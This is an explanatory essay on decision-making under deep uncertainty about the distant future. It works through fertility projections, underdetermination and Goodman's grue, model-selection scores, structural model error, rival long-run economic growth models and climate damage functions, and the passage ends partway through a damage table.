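# Deciding about the distant future when models and worldviews disagree

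## What kind of uncertainty is this, and what is a worldview?

Decision theory, ethics and policy analysis all study choices whose effects last for centuries. Nobody can check forecasts of those effects until long after the choice, a difficulty that ordinary planning mostly avoids. Several forecasts may fit everything observed so far and still describe very different worlds three hundred years from now. People also disagree about which of those worlds would be better, and better forecasting would not end that disagreement.

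Suppose a regulator must decide whether to license a drug that slows ageing and would raise life expectancy from 80 years to 120. Licensing it would be nearly irreversible, because no government could plausibly take the drug away from a billion people who expect to live another sixty years on it. Writers on the subject call this *lock-in*, a state in which some feature of the future has become very hard to reverse. The right decision depends a good deal on how many children people will have in the 2200s. If the number of births holds steady, making lives 50% longer eventually makes the population 50% larger, so ten billion people become fifteen billion. If each generation is much smaller than the last, the population is shrinking anyway, and longer lives slow the decline. Crowding is a serious objection to the drug in the first case but hardly one in the second.

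The regulator cannot find out which world is coming. No society has ever had a life expectancy of 120, so there are no data on birth rates in such a society.

### Models and the data behind them

A *model* is a set of assumptions, usually with equations, that describes how some part of the world behaves and so makes predictions possible. Population forecasts start from a model in which a country's population next year equals its population this year, plus births and immigrants, minus deaths and emigrants. Nobody disputes this model, because it is bookkeeping, but forecasters disagree about its inputs, especially fertility.

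Raftery, Alkema and Gerland (2014), in *Bayesian Population Projections for the United Nations*, describe the fertility model that the UN adopted for its 2010 projections. It works with the total fertility rate, the average number of children a woman would bear if she lived her whole life under today's birth rates at each age. In country after country this rate has started somewhere between four and eight, fallen slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, and ended up below about 2.1, the level at which a generation replaces itself. For countries that have come out at the bottom of this slide, a single equation takes over:

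f(t+1) − μ = ρ × (f(t) − μ) + b(t)

Here f(t) is fertility in one five-year period, μ is the level fertility drifts towards in the long run, ρ is the share of the gap between f(t) and μ that remains after five years, and b(t) is a random shock. The UN's version sets μ at 2.1 for every country. Raftery and his colleagues used 54 observations from 21 countries to estimate ρ at 0.89 and the typical size of the shock at 0.10 children.

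The model's *observed range* is the set of times and conditions from which those observations come. The range is narrow. For most countries the record holds at most twelve five-year periods, and of the 21 countries that supplied the 54 observations, 19 are European and the others are the United States and Singapore. *Extrapolation* is the use of a model to predict outside its observed range. When fitted to data from 1950 to 1990, the UN method projected the populations of 159 countries from 1990 to 2010 with reasonable accuracy. But that test covered only twenty years, under conditions not very different from the ones before. The UN's projections run to 2100, and the regulator would like to know about 2300.

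### One forecast, uncertain in several ways

*Parameter uncertainty* means not knowing the right numbers for a model whose form everyone accepts. For a country with a fertility rate of 1.5, the equation with ρ at 0.89 predicts on average a rate of about 1.91 after fifty years. If the true value of ρ were 0.95, the prediction would be 1.74. That difference matters for planning schools or pensions, but the rate eventually rises to 2.1 with either value, and ρ only affects how fast. Uncertainty inside an accepted model can be large. For Egypt's population in 2100, Raftery and colleagues give an 80 per cent range of 96 to 184 million.

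*Model uncertainty* means not knowing which form of model is right. The UN's demographers assumed the figure of 2.1 rather than estimating it from data. Basten, Coleman and Gu objected in 2012 that birth rates had recovered mainly in Europe, which gave no reason to expect the same in Korea, Japan, Hong Kong, Singapore or Taiwan. Without necessarily accepting the objection, Raftery and his colleagues built a version in which each country has its own long-run level. The projections barely changed for most of the 21 countries, but Singapore's settled at 1.5 instead of 2.1.

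So part of a dispute about models became a dispute about a parameter, which is progress because data bear on it. But the revised version still assumes that each country has some fixed level to which its fertility returns. The sample is also a problem, because a country entered it only after two consecutive five-year rises in fertility from below 2. A model fitted to countries that had already rebounded would probably predict rebounds.

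Other researchers start from different assumptions and project no recovery in fertility. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), fitted a model to data from 236 countries since 1950. The model combines a worldwide component with a separate trend for each country. They found that 219 of the country trends point down and none is levelling off, and they argue that nothing in an economy pushes fertility back to 2.1 children per woman. Aris (2026) reports in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* that their paper puts the peak of world population at 2056, whereas the United Nations (2024) expects it in the mid-2080s, at around 10.3 billion.

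The parties disagree about the present as well as the future, so this is not purely a case of two models fitted to the same facts. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick think that humanity is probably below replacement already, while the IMF's *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025) puts the current world rate at 2.24 and projects a fall below 2.1 only around 2050. The parties may also be looking at different quantities. In *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, Geruso and Spears (2026) distinguish yearly birth rates from the number of children that women born in a given period have over their whole lives. Yearly rates can dip and recover when women merely postpone having children, but the lifetime figure, where it has fallen low, has not afterwards rebounded. A rebound in the yearly rates of 21 countries is therefore weaker evidence of a lasting recovery than it looks, and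 Geruso and Spears judge persistent low fertility likely but not certain.

The choice of long-run fertility level has a modest effect on projected population over a few decades, but accounts for nearly all of the result over centuries. Without migration or changes in mortality, each generation replaces itself at 2.1 children per woman. At 1.85, the long-run level in the UN's 2008 projections, each generation is 88 per cent the size of the one before, and after ten generations the population is 28 per cent of its starting size. At 1.5, it is under 4 per cent after the same ten generations. Lutz and KC (2010), in *Dimensions of global population projections*, make the same point about published forecasts, in which whether the world's population peaks, and how steeply it then falls, depends mainly on the assumed long-term fertility. When the UN extended its projections to the year 2300 in a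 2004 study, all of its fertility scenarios were very close to replacement. Spears, Vyas and colleagues (2023), in *Long-term population projections*, examined futures in which fertility stays low and found that, without a recovery, about four-fifths of all births that will ever happen have already happened.

*Deep uncertainty* is the situation in which the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the model or the probabilities. Forecasts for 2100 come close to this already. The blog endtropy, in *UN World Population Prospects 2024 Summary of Results*, quotes the UN's own comparison of three forecasts:

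| Forecaster | World population in 2100 | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations (2024) | 10.2 billion | 9.0 to 11.4 billion |
| Wittgenstein Centre, a demographic research centre in Vienna (2023) | 9.9 billion | none quoted |
| Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, in Seattle (2020) | 8.8 billion | 6.8 to 11.8 billion |

All three models do the same bookkeeping but differ in what drives fertility. Earth4All's *E4A People and Planet Report* (2023) characterises the UN's approach as purely statistical, the Vienna approach as putting education first, and the Seattle approach as adding health and contraception. The Seattle institute's central estimate lies below the bottom of the UN's 95 per cent range. Some of that gap may come from the four years between the two forecasts, but it also arises because such a range expresses only how unsure the forecasters would be if their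 model were right. Combining the three forecasts into one range would require a probability for each model, and there is no agreed method for finding those probabilities.

*Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, by policy researchers at RAND, also uses the term "deep uncertainty" for cases where people do not know or cannot agree on how to value the outcomes. Unlike the other items, this one concerns values, and it leads on to worldviews.

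Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, used *risk* for cases in which people know the distribution of outcomes, from calculation or past statistics, and *uncertainty* for cases so nearly unique that there is no group of similar cases to count. An insurer's fire claims are an example of risk, and the global birth rate in 2250 is an example of uncertainty.

Knight also noticed that people who face a one-off decision tend to express their opinion as a probability anyway. A degree of belief expressed as a probability is now called a *credence*. A regulator might have a credence of 0.3 that world fertility will return to 2.1 and stay there. A regulator who thinks the evidence supports no single number might instead have an *imprecise credence*, such as "somewhere between 0.1 and 0.6".

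### What a worldview contains

Even with a perfect forecast, the regulator would still have to judge how good or bad the predicted outcome is. Someone who thinks it good in itself that more people should live happy lives will regard a shrinking population as a great loss, while someone who cares only about how well life goes for the people who do exist may see no loss in it. The two could disagree in this way even if they agreed on all the population figures.

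In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Karnofsky uses *worldview* to mean a set of "highly debatable (and perhaps impossible to evaluate)" beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving. He was writing as a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving, but the definition works equally well if "giving" is replaced with "action". A worldview in this sense combines empirical beliefs about how the world works with moral beliefs about what matters.

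His main example includes both parts. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation prevents the loss of one year of human life for roughly every $100. Karnofsky's organisation estimated that campaigns directed at companies spare over 200 hens from cages for each dollar. If each hen gets two years that are 25 per cent better, $1 buys the equivalent of 100 hen-years, and $100 buys 10,000. These are empirical beliefs, and further research could correct them. How much a hen's year counts relative to a human's is a moral belief. If they count equally, the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the malaria charity. If a hen's year counts for a hundredth as much, they still do 100 times as much good, and if it counts for nothing, they do none.

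A common way to handle such doubts is to calculate an *expected value*, the sum of each outcome's value times its probability. Karnofsky imagines someone who sees a 10 per cent chance that chickens deserve a tenth of the weight of humans. Suppose that this person otherwise gives chickens no weight. Taking the malaria charity's good per dollar as 1, the campaigns then have an expected value of

0.10 × (0.10 × 10,000) + 0.90 × 0 = 100

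and they win easily. With a credence of one in ten thousand in place of one in ten, the answer is 0.1 and the malaria charity wins. Karnofsky's own complaint about calculations of this kind is that most of the inputs would be poorly grounded, and that it is unclear how much weight a result with such inputs deserves. He counts this as a further kind of uncertainty, which he calls methodological: uncertainty about how to handle uncertainty. Two people could agree on the facts about hens and on the moral standing of hens, and still disagree about whether to act on the number 100.

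In practice, worldviews mix moral and empirical beliefs. The view that preventing global catastrophes should come before everything else usually combines a moral belief, that people who will live centuries from now count as much as people alive today, with an empirical one, that actions taken now can affect those people's prospects in a foreseeable way. The view depends on both beliefs, and critics who reject different ones may have little else in common. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, the funder's current statement of its approach, similarly describes worldviews as assumptions about what matters morally and about how change happens. The funder works with four worldviews, which focus respectively on measurable gains in health and wellbeing, often among the world's poorest people, on preventing rare catastrophes, on scientific and technological progress, and on animal welfare.

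### Three claims to examine

The ageing drug, unlike the choice between hens and malaria nets, involves *expanded capabilities*, which are new things that people become able to do. The capabilities that matter most for the distant future are those that could greatly change how many people there will be or what they will be like, and a drug that adds forty years to every life might do both.

With these terms in place, the position that needs examining comes down to three linked claims:

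1. Fit to present evidence does not fix the distant future. Models that match the observed range about equally well can give very different pictures of what lies outside it.
2. New capabilities make the choice of theory matter more. Moral theories and wider worldviews that agree on familiar choices can give opposite advice on the choices that expanded capabilities open up.
3. Strategy should take account of both facts. People who make decisions with very long effects should choose with the whole spread of plausible models and worldviews in view.

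The claim about strategy is the most open to dispute. Someone could accept that models diverge and moral theories conflict, yet still think we should act on the most likely model, or average over all the models and choose the option with the highest expected value. Planners who look for a *robust strategy*, one that does acceptably well across many plausible models though it may be best in none, reject both approaches. Karnofsky concluded instead that a large funder who finds several worldviews plausible should put substantial money behind each.

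## Why can models that fit the same evidence disagree about the distant future?

Two curves simple enough to work out by hand show how a good fit to present evidence can leave the distant future open. An exponential curve starts at 1 and doubles every period. A logistic curve starts at the same point and at first grows almost exactly as fast, but it slows down as it nears a ceiling. With a ceiling of 1,000, its value is

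1000x / (999 + x)

where x is the exponential's value at the same moment. While x is small, the bottom of the fraction is close to 1,000 and the result is close to x. Once x is far above 1,000, the result is close to 1,000 and stays there. A second logistic curve, with a ceiling of a million, behaves the same way but much later.

| Doublings | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000,000 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
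|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 32 | 31 |
| 8 | 256 | 256 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,023 | 506 |
| 20 | about 1,050,000 | about 512,000 | 999 |

Suppose the ceiling is 1,000, and someone measures the quantity at the start and after each of the first five doublings, with a typical error of 5 per cent. The exponential and the true curve are never more than about 3 per cent apart in this period, so the typical error is larger than the gap. Even an observer who knew the starting value and the initial growth rate exactly would find that the exponential fits the six measurements better than the true curve does about 36 times in 100. Real observers also have to estimate those two numbers, which makes the curves even harder to tell apart, because a slightly slower exponential stays within 1 per cent of the true curve at all six points.

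The gap between the curves is roughly x divided by the ceiling, as long as x is far below the ceiling. Measurements that stop at 32 would probably rule out a ceiling of 50, but they give almost no evidence about whether the ceiling is a thousand, a million or absent. Models that fit equally well often differ by a term like this, which is tiny in the observed range but dominates outside it.

More precise instruments would help here, but only because the choice is already down to three curves. Take any curve through six exact measurements, at n = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and add

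c × n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5)

The added term is zero at every measured point, so the fit stays perfect for any value of c. Setting c to 0.1 raises the value after 20 periods from the exponential's 1.05 million to 3.84 million.

### Underdetermination and grue

Philosophers speak of *underdetermination* when the evidence is compatible with more than one theory. The French physicist Pierre Duhem gave a classic argument for it in 1906. A hypothesis predicts nothing observable until a scientist adds assumptions about the instruments, the surroundings and the absence of disturbances. If the prediction then fails, logic shows that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but not which.

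In *The Role of Quantitative Models in Science*, Oreskes describes how astronomers tested Copernicus's theory that the Earth moves, which implied that the stars should seem to shift with the seasons. They found no shift, and many of them rejected the theory. But the stars were much further away than they assumed, and their instruments were too crude to detect the shift. No rule determines whether a failed prediction is the fault of the theory or of the other assumptions used to test it. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's law and proposed an unseen planet, and observers found Neptune in 1846. He also proposed an unseen planet to explain why Mercury strayed, but no such planet existed and Newton's law was at fault.

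Forecasters have the same freedom. If a country's fertility stays at 1.3 when the UN's equation predicts a recovery, they can abandon the equation or attribute the error to the random shock.

The American philosopher W. V. Quine went further in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), arguing that people can keep any statement if they revise enough of their other beliefs. He later argued that two complete theories of the world could agree on every possible observation and still conflict. Larry Laudan objected that reconciling a theory with the evidence is easy, and does not show that the evidence supports it as well as its rivals. That seems right, but long-range forecasting faces a problem even if Quine's stronger claims are false. The exponential and the logistic make different predictions about things we can observe, and measurements at the tenth doubling would settle which is right. Lawrence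 Sklar called this kind of underdetermination transient. It is still a serious problem for the regulator with the ageing drug, who has to decide before the relevant measurements exist.

Nelson Goodman's puzzle, from *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), concerns which patterns in the data we are entitled to extend. Call an object *grue* if someone examines it before the year 2100 and it is green, or if nobody examines it before 2100 and it is blue. The argument then runs:

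1. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is green.
2. All those examinations took place before 2100, so every one of those emeralds is also grue.
3. If a generalisation gains support from its instances, "all emeralds are grue" has exactly as much support as "all emeralds are green".
4. The two generalisations conflict about any emerald that nobody examines before 2100, which would be blue on one and green on the other.
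5. So the count of past instances cannot tell us what colour to expect.

Goodman argued that whether a word's definition has to mention a date depends on which words you start with, so the date in the definition of "grue" doesn't make it a trick word. Someone brought up on "grue" and "bleen" (blue if examined before 2100 and otherwise green) would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before 2100, and otherwise bleen", so "green" would seem suspicious to them. Goodman's own solution was to trust the terms that people have used successfully in past predictions. This works well for emeralds but helps less with a life expectancy of 120, because no term has a record of successful predictions for life expectancies that high.

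In Goodman's "grue" puzzle, the green emeralds observed so far also fit a rule that predicts blue ones later, though nobody seriously expects those. The dispute over the UN's fertility model had much the same form, but both generalisations were plausible. Nearly all the recoveries in the model's data were European, so nearly the same cases supported "low fertility recovers" and "low fertility recovers in Europe", but only the first predicts a recovery in Korea.

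### What model-selection scores measure

Statisticians have better tools than counting instances. The oldest is a preference for simpler models, usually those with fewer adjustable numbers. Within the range of the data, this preference makes sense because a curve with many adjustable numbers will fit the noise. Beyond that range, it makes sense only if the world stays simple in the relevant way. It can also mislead, because an exponential curve is simpler than a logistic one, yet few things in a finite world can double for ever.

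Two common scores turn the trade-off between fit and simplicity into arithmetic:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters, n is the number of observations, and L is the likelihood, the probability of the observed data under the model with its best-fitting parameter values. Lower scores are better. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) estimates how well each model would predict new data from the same source. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) approximates how probable the data are under each model, averaged over its possible parameter values. It therefore also approximates which model is more probable given the data, if all the models were considered equally probable beforehand.

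In the example, the logistic has one more parameter than the exponential, the ceiling. With six measurements, this parameter adds a penalty of 2 points on AIC and 1.8 on BIC. The logistic is the true curve, but on average it improves the fit term by at most about 1 point, and a useless extra parameter would do nearly as well by chance. Both scores will therefore usually favour the exponential, whose forecast for the twentieth doubling is a thousand times too high. AIC is still working correctly, because the exponential is better for predicting new measurements over the first five doublings. If measurements continue to the eighth doubling, the average improvement rises to between 6 and 7 points and both scores usually favour the logistic, but by then the quantity has reached a fifth of its ceiling.

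*Cross-validation* is more direct. The analyst hides part of the data, fits each model to the rest, and checks which one predicts the hidden part best. If the hidden points are scattered among the others, this tests how well a model fills gaps. Hiding the latest points, as the check of the UN's method on 1990 to 2010 did, is a harder test. But neither version can test a model beyond the end of the record, so a good result carries over to 2300 only if conditions then resemble those of the test.

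Continually checking models against new data does not always solve the problem. *The Forecast Trap* (Boettiger, 2022) describes a simulated fishery whose manager has two models, both consistent with the limited historical data, and uses each to set fishing levels. One model forecasts the numbers of bass and cormorants accurately, but the policy based on it achieves only 38 per cent of the best attainable result. The other forecasts badly but leads to nearly the best result. In a further simulation, the manager starts out 99 per cent confident in the model that leads to the better result and updates on each year's observations, but still ends up with fewer fish and smaller harvests than that model alone would have delivered. The bad policy produces the conditions in which its model predicts well, so the manager sees little sign of a problem. Boettiger does not claim to know how common such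 traps are, and simulations could not show that. They show that a model's accuracy under present conditions can be a poor guide to a choice that changes those conditions.

### Errors in a model's structure

A forecast can go wrong because the forecaster measured today's situation inaccurately or because the model's equations are wrong. The second problem is called *structural model error*, and no choice of parameter values can remove it. Chaos theory made the first problem famous as the butterfly effect, in which a tiny difference now leads to a large difference later. Forecasters can partly address this first problem by running the model from many slightly different starting points and reporting probabilities instead of a single outcome.

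That remedy assumes that the equations are right. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, tested what happens when they are very slightly wrong. In their imaginary pond, a modeller believes that next week's fish density will be 4r(1 − r), where r is this week's density as a share of the maximum the pond can hold. This equation, the logistic map, is chaotic. The true equation differs from it by at most 0.005 in any one week. The researchers took 1,024 starting densities compatible with a single observation and ran them all forward under both equations. After two and four weeks, the two sets of probabilities overlapped fairly well. After eight weeks they hardly overlapped, so the modeller was confidently expecting things that would not happen.

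They repeated this from 2,048 randomly chosen starts, and at eight weeks the modeller's probabilities were roughly right in only about a quarter of cases. They then imagined casinos, each with £1 million, that set their odds from the modeller's four-week forecasts, when the probabilities still look sound. The gamblers have no more information than the casinos and bet by a fixed rule. Most of the casinos went bust within a few rounds, and the last closed after 40. They call this kind of failure the *hawkmoth effect*. They want anyone who forecasts with a nonlinear model, one whose outputs are not proportional to its inputs, to show first that small structural errors will stay small.

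Winsberg and Goodwin (2016), in *The adventures of climate science in the sweet land of idle arguments*, reply that this is an argument by analogy from a fish pond, and that most of its claims are overstated. *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg, 2017) gives a fuller mathematical reply. The original argument relies on structural stability, which very roughly means that every sufficiently similar set of equations produces a similar overall pattern of behaviour. Many systems lack this property. But a system can lack it because just one of the similar sets of equations produces a different pattern, and even that set's forecasts may be only slightly off. Nabergall and colleagues point out that the solar system is structurally unstable, yet astronomers predict it extremely well.

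Frigg and Smith's critics accept that small structural differences between models sometimes matter a great deal. Seven to ten days before Hurricane Sandy reached New York, the European weather model predicted the landfall accurately, while the American one predicted that the storm would head out to sea. The critics conclude that we have to find out case by case whether such differences matter. In *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, Frigg and Smith (2022) maintain that these criticisms fail, and restate their claim as one about structurally unstable models.

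The critics seem to have the stronger mathematical argument. Frigg and colleagues admitted in 2014 that they had plausibility arguments but no rigorous proof that the effect is general. But the practical worry about very long forecasts remains, because case-by-case evidence requires a record of forecasts and outcomes, and no such record exists for forecasts three centuries ahead.

In the pond example, the two sets of probabilities looked alike again by weeks 16 and 32, because both equations settle into a similar long-run pattern. Someone who wanted only the average density over many years might do quite well with the wrong equation. Frigg and colleagues warn against expecting this elsewhere. In the example with the ceiling, the exponential and the logistic disagree most in the long run, and no chaos is involved.

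### Why more detail may not help

In *Escape from model-land*, Thompson and Smith (2019) use *model-land* to mean the imaginary place where a model's assumptions all hold and its probabilities are the real ones. They describe two ways out. For "weather-like" tasks, where the same model makes hundreds of forecasts, forecasters can compare the forecasts with what happened. For "climate-like" tasks, there may be only one forecast, and its outcome arrives long after the model is obsolete, so forecasters have to use expert judgement about the model's known faults and say openly how likely it is to be wrong. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change did this in 2013, when it judged that the temperature in 2100 had only about a two-in-three chance of falling inside the models' 90 per cent range, which raised the chance of an outcome outside the range from 10 per cent to about 33 per cent.

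A more natural response is to add what the model leaves out. Oreskes calls the difficulty with this the complexity paradox. Each added process brings new quantities to measure and new assumptions about how they interact. She cites a 1973 study of ecological models by O'Neill, in which extra variables reduced systematic bias while measurement errors accumulated. Complexity also makes tests harder to interpret, because a model with many adjustable parts can match past data even when its basic idea is wrong. Ptolemy's followers, for example, kept an Earth-centred model of the universe for centuries by adding circles to the planets' paths.

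However, factors left out of a model still affect the real system. Elder, Moreno-Cruz and colleagues (2026) note in *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* that the number of things that could go wrong depends on the system, not the model. With 15 independent uncertain quantities, there is about an even chance that at least one will turn out more than two standard deviations from its expected value. Leaving something out can be disastrous. Thompson and Smith mention that central banks used economic models with no financial sector, so the models may well have been unable to produce the banking collapse of 2007–08. Detail is therefore worth adding when modellers can test whether it improves predictions, but they usually cannot test this for the distant future.

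### When a known mechanism licenses a long forecast

Some long-range predictions can be trusted despite underdetermination and grue. Astronomers predict eclipses to the minute, long in advance. They can do this because they know what makes the Moon move and have evidence for it from other sources, rather than just extending a curve through past eclipses.

The same kind of knowledge would settle the example of the two curves. Suppose the growing quantity is a colony of bacteria in a sealed flask. A biologist who has measured how much sugar each bacterium needs and how much the flask holds can calculate the ceiling of 1,000 at the first doubling, when the growth curve shows almost no sign of it. In a later set of slides, *Escape from Model Land*, Thompson (2025) says that confidence in an extrapolation comes from judging whether the model's assumptions will continue to hold. A well-tested mechanism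 provides evidence for that judgement.

Oreskes attributes the success of planetary prediction to features that other sciences mostly lack. An eclipse involves only three bodies. Astronomers can measure their sizes and orbits, which barely change over the period of the forecast. The motions repeat, people have recorded them for millennia, and mistakes come to light quickly enough to correct. She adds, as a warning, that Ptolemy's system predicted the planets more accurately than Copernicus's until Kepler introduced elliptical orbits. A long run of successful predictions therefore does not prove that a model has the right mechanism, and a wrong mechanism is most dangerous when conditions change.

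Putting these points together, a mechanism supports a forecast far outside the observed range if four conditions hold:

- People have tested the mechanism in ways that do not depend on the curve they want to extend, as the biologist did with the sugar.
- The quantities that drive it are few and measurable, and they will either stay fixed or change in a way that is itself predictable.
- Nothing left out of the model will grow large enough to matter before the forecast date.
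- Errors grow slowly compared with the length of the forecast.

Even the planets meet the last condition only for a limited time. The astronomer Jacques Laskar calculated that an error of 15 metres in the Earth's position today would grow to about 150 million kilometres after 100 million years.

Population forecasts meet the conditions in part. Everyone who will be over 80 in 2100 is already alive, and death rates usually change slowly, so demographers can say a good deal about the number of old people at the end of this century. The number of births in 2250 is harder to forecast because it depends on choices by people whose grandparents are not yet born, and researchers have no tested mechanism that determines how many children those people will want. The ageing drug would make even the forecast of old people unreliable because it would change death rates.

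## How far apart do fitted models end up in real cases?

Published forecasts diverge in the same way as the exponential and the logistic, often by far more than the rival population forecasts for 2100 do. The equations behind some forecasts of economic growth, climate damage and AI progress are simple enough to compare directly.

### Economic growth

World economic growth has sped up over the very long run. In an article for Open Philanthropy, David Roodman, then an adviser there, notes that world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, whereas the earliest doublings surely took millennia. This speed-up could be a few jumps between steady growth rates or one continuous acceleration. Choosing between these descriptions makes a large difference to forecasts, though it hardly affects an account of the past.

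Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, a paper he revised until 2000, chose jumps. He used 54 estimates of world output going back two million years. When a new kind of economy grows up inside an old one, he combines the two with

y = (x^a + z^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the size of the old economy, z is the size of the new one, and each grows exponentially at its own rate. The number a controls the transition. If a is 1, the two simply add up. A larger a makes the switch more sudden, and an a near zero makes it very gradual. His preferred fit has three "modes" of growth:

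| Mode | Doubling time | Date it became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 |

The figure of 6.3 years is the doubling time the economy would approach once industry had completely taken over. Hanson put the actual doubling time in 2000 at about 15 years, because in his fit the transition was still under way. The fit's average error was 1.7 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the best-fitting hyperbola, a curve of continuous acceleration that reached infinity in 2004.

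To forecast the next jump, Hanson assumed that it would resemble earlier ones. Industry doubled about 150 times as fast as farming, farming about 250 times as fast as hunting, and hunting about 150 times as fast as the size of the largest animal brains, which he counts as an earlier mode. A speed-up of this size would cut the doubling time from 6.3 years to between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. To estimate the date, he assumed that the industrial mode would last for as many doublings as one of its predecessors. One way of counting doublings gives 1976, 1996 or 2072, and another gives 2067, 2075 or 2120. In the more cautious December 2000 version, Hanson writes that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, with a doubling time of days.

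That is a lot to infer from three past speed-ups, one of which concerns animal brains. Hanson tested his approach by fitting it only to data up to 1900. The three-mode model predicted 22-fold growth over the twentieth century, and a variant that adds up four exponentials predicted 35-fold. Actual growth was 37-fold. Both models have overestimated growth since he wrote, as output only doubled between 2000 and 2019, while his fitted numbers imply growth of about 2.7-fold in the three-mode model and about 2.4-fold in the four-exponential one.

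Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, chose continuous acceleration. Without its random shocks and a smaller correction term, his model is

dy/dt = s × y^(1 + B)

where y is world output and s and B are positive constants. The growth rate is then s × y^B, so a larger economy grows faster. Suppose B is 1 and the next doubling takes 20 years. The one after takes 10 years, then 5, then 2.5, and infinitely many doublings fit into 40 years. Output reaches infinity on a definite date, and it does so for any positive B.

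The random shocks let Roodman attach probabilities to different paths instead of drawing a single curve. Most historical observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the fitted model's predictions, which is a good fit. Starting from output in 2019, the model predicts that an explosion is practically certain, with a median date of 2047.

Roodman does not expect infinite output, and he says the projection essentially contradicts the laws of physics. When he includes natural resources that growth can use up, the explosion can turn into a collapse. He takes the fit as a sign that the world economy is unstable over long periods, and he admits that the model does not reproduce the steady growth of recent decades well. Older hyperbolic projections also have a poor record. In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to world population that went to infinity on 13 November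 2026, but population growth slowed.

Charles Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, began with a theory of where growth comes from. People produce ideas, and ideas make people more productive. In a simple version,

growth rate of A = α × N / A^β

where A is the stock of ideas, N is the number of people, α is a constant, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the stock grows. Assume that income per person is proportional to A. If the population keeps growing, so does income. If the population shrinks by a fixed share η every year, the flow of ideas dries up and income approaches a ceiling:

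final income / present income = (1 + βg/η)^(1/β)

Here g is today's growth rate, and the ratio approaches e^(g/η) as β approaches zero. Suppose incomes now grow by 2 per cent a year and the population shrinks by 1 per cent a year, which is roughly what a fertility rate of 1.5 implies if generations are thirty years apart. People eventually become 7.4 times as rich as today if β is zero, and 1.9 times as rich if β is 3.

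Even the more generous version is hard to tell from steady growth at first. After 20 years, incomes are 1.44 times today's level in Jones's model and 1.49 times with steady 2 per cent growth. After 300 years, they are 6.7 times today's level in Jones's model and about 400 times with steady growth.

| Model | What drives growth | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Occasional jumps to a faster mode | A jump perhaps around 2070, then doublings every few weeks |
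| Roodman | A larger economy grows faster | Explosion, with a median date of 2047 |
| Jones | People produce ideas | If population falls by 1 per cent a year, incomes level off at 2 to 7 times today's |

Explosion and stagnation can come from the same theory. In 1993 Michael Kremer explained the past acceleration of growth by assuming that more people produce more technology and that, for most of history, better technology led to more people. Together these assumptions give hyperbolic growth. If people have fewer children as they get richer, Jones's result follows instead. So the disagreement is largely about how many people, or other producers of ideas, there will be. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* adds that doubling times far below 10 to 20 years would require radical changes in fertility, but that this limit might not apply if machines can replace human labour, which has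 no precedent in economic history.

The main objection to the long historical curves is that much of the ancient data is close to guesswork, as Ben Garfinkel argues in *Does economic history point toward a singularity* (2020). Nobody measured world output in 5000 BC, so Hanson's source, the economic historian Brad De Long, calculated it from population estimates by assuming a fixed relation between population growth and income per person. Those estimates partly reflect the estimators' ideas about how populations grow, so fitting a growth model to the resulting figures may simply recover those ideas.

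The apparent acceleration is also sensitive to errors in the population estimates. McEvedy and Jones (1978), whose estimates underlie much of this work, put world population at about 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500. On these figures, population doubled about every 1,850 years before AD 1 and every 1,130 years afterwards. But the estimates could easily be off by more than 50%. If the population in AD 1 was really 255 million, 50% higher than their estimate, the doubling times would be about 1,670 and 2,040 years, and the acceleration would disappear.

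Roodman replied that critics also need to say what kind of errors they mean. If someone draws a curve and calls every deviation from it an error, "every model then fits", including an S-curve or the Manhattan skyline. But he conceded that with data this bad, sophisticated mathematics may give no more insight than verbal debate.

Garfinkel's objection seriously weakens both Hanson's model and Roodman's. It leaves the Industrial Revolution as the only undisputed acceleration, and we cannot tell from a single acceleration whether growth speeds up in jumps or continuously. Jones's model avoids this problem because it needs no ancient data, but the income ceiling it forecasts is very sensitive to β and to fertility in future centuries. With β at zero, final income is 7.4 times today's if population shrinks by 1 per cent a year, and about 150 times today's if it shrinks by 0.4 per cent.

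### Climate damage

Economists who compare the cost of cutting emissions with the cost of warming need a *damage function*, an equation that converts a rise in global temperature into an economic loss. Weitzman (2012), in *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages*, compared two of them. The standard one is quadratic, and he took its coefficient from DICE, a widely used model of the economy and climate by William Nordhaus:

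loss = 1 − 1 / (1 + (T/20.46)^2)

T is the warming in degrees Celsius. Weitzman's alternative has one extra term:

loss = 1 − 1 / (1 + (T/20.46)^2 + (T/6.081)^6.754)

He expresses the loss as a share of consumption. To include harms that do not appear in output statistics, he converts them into the fall in consumption that would be equally bad.

| Warming | Loss, quadratic | Loss, Weitzman's function |
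|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 1% | 1% |
| 3°C | 2% | 3% |
| 4°C | 4% | 9% |
| 6°C | 8% | 50% |
| 12°C | 26% | 99% |

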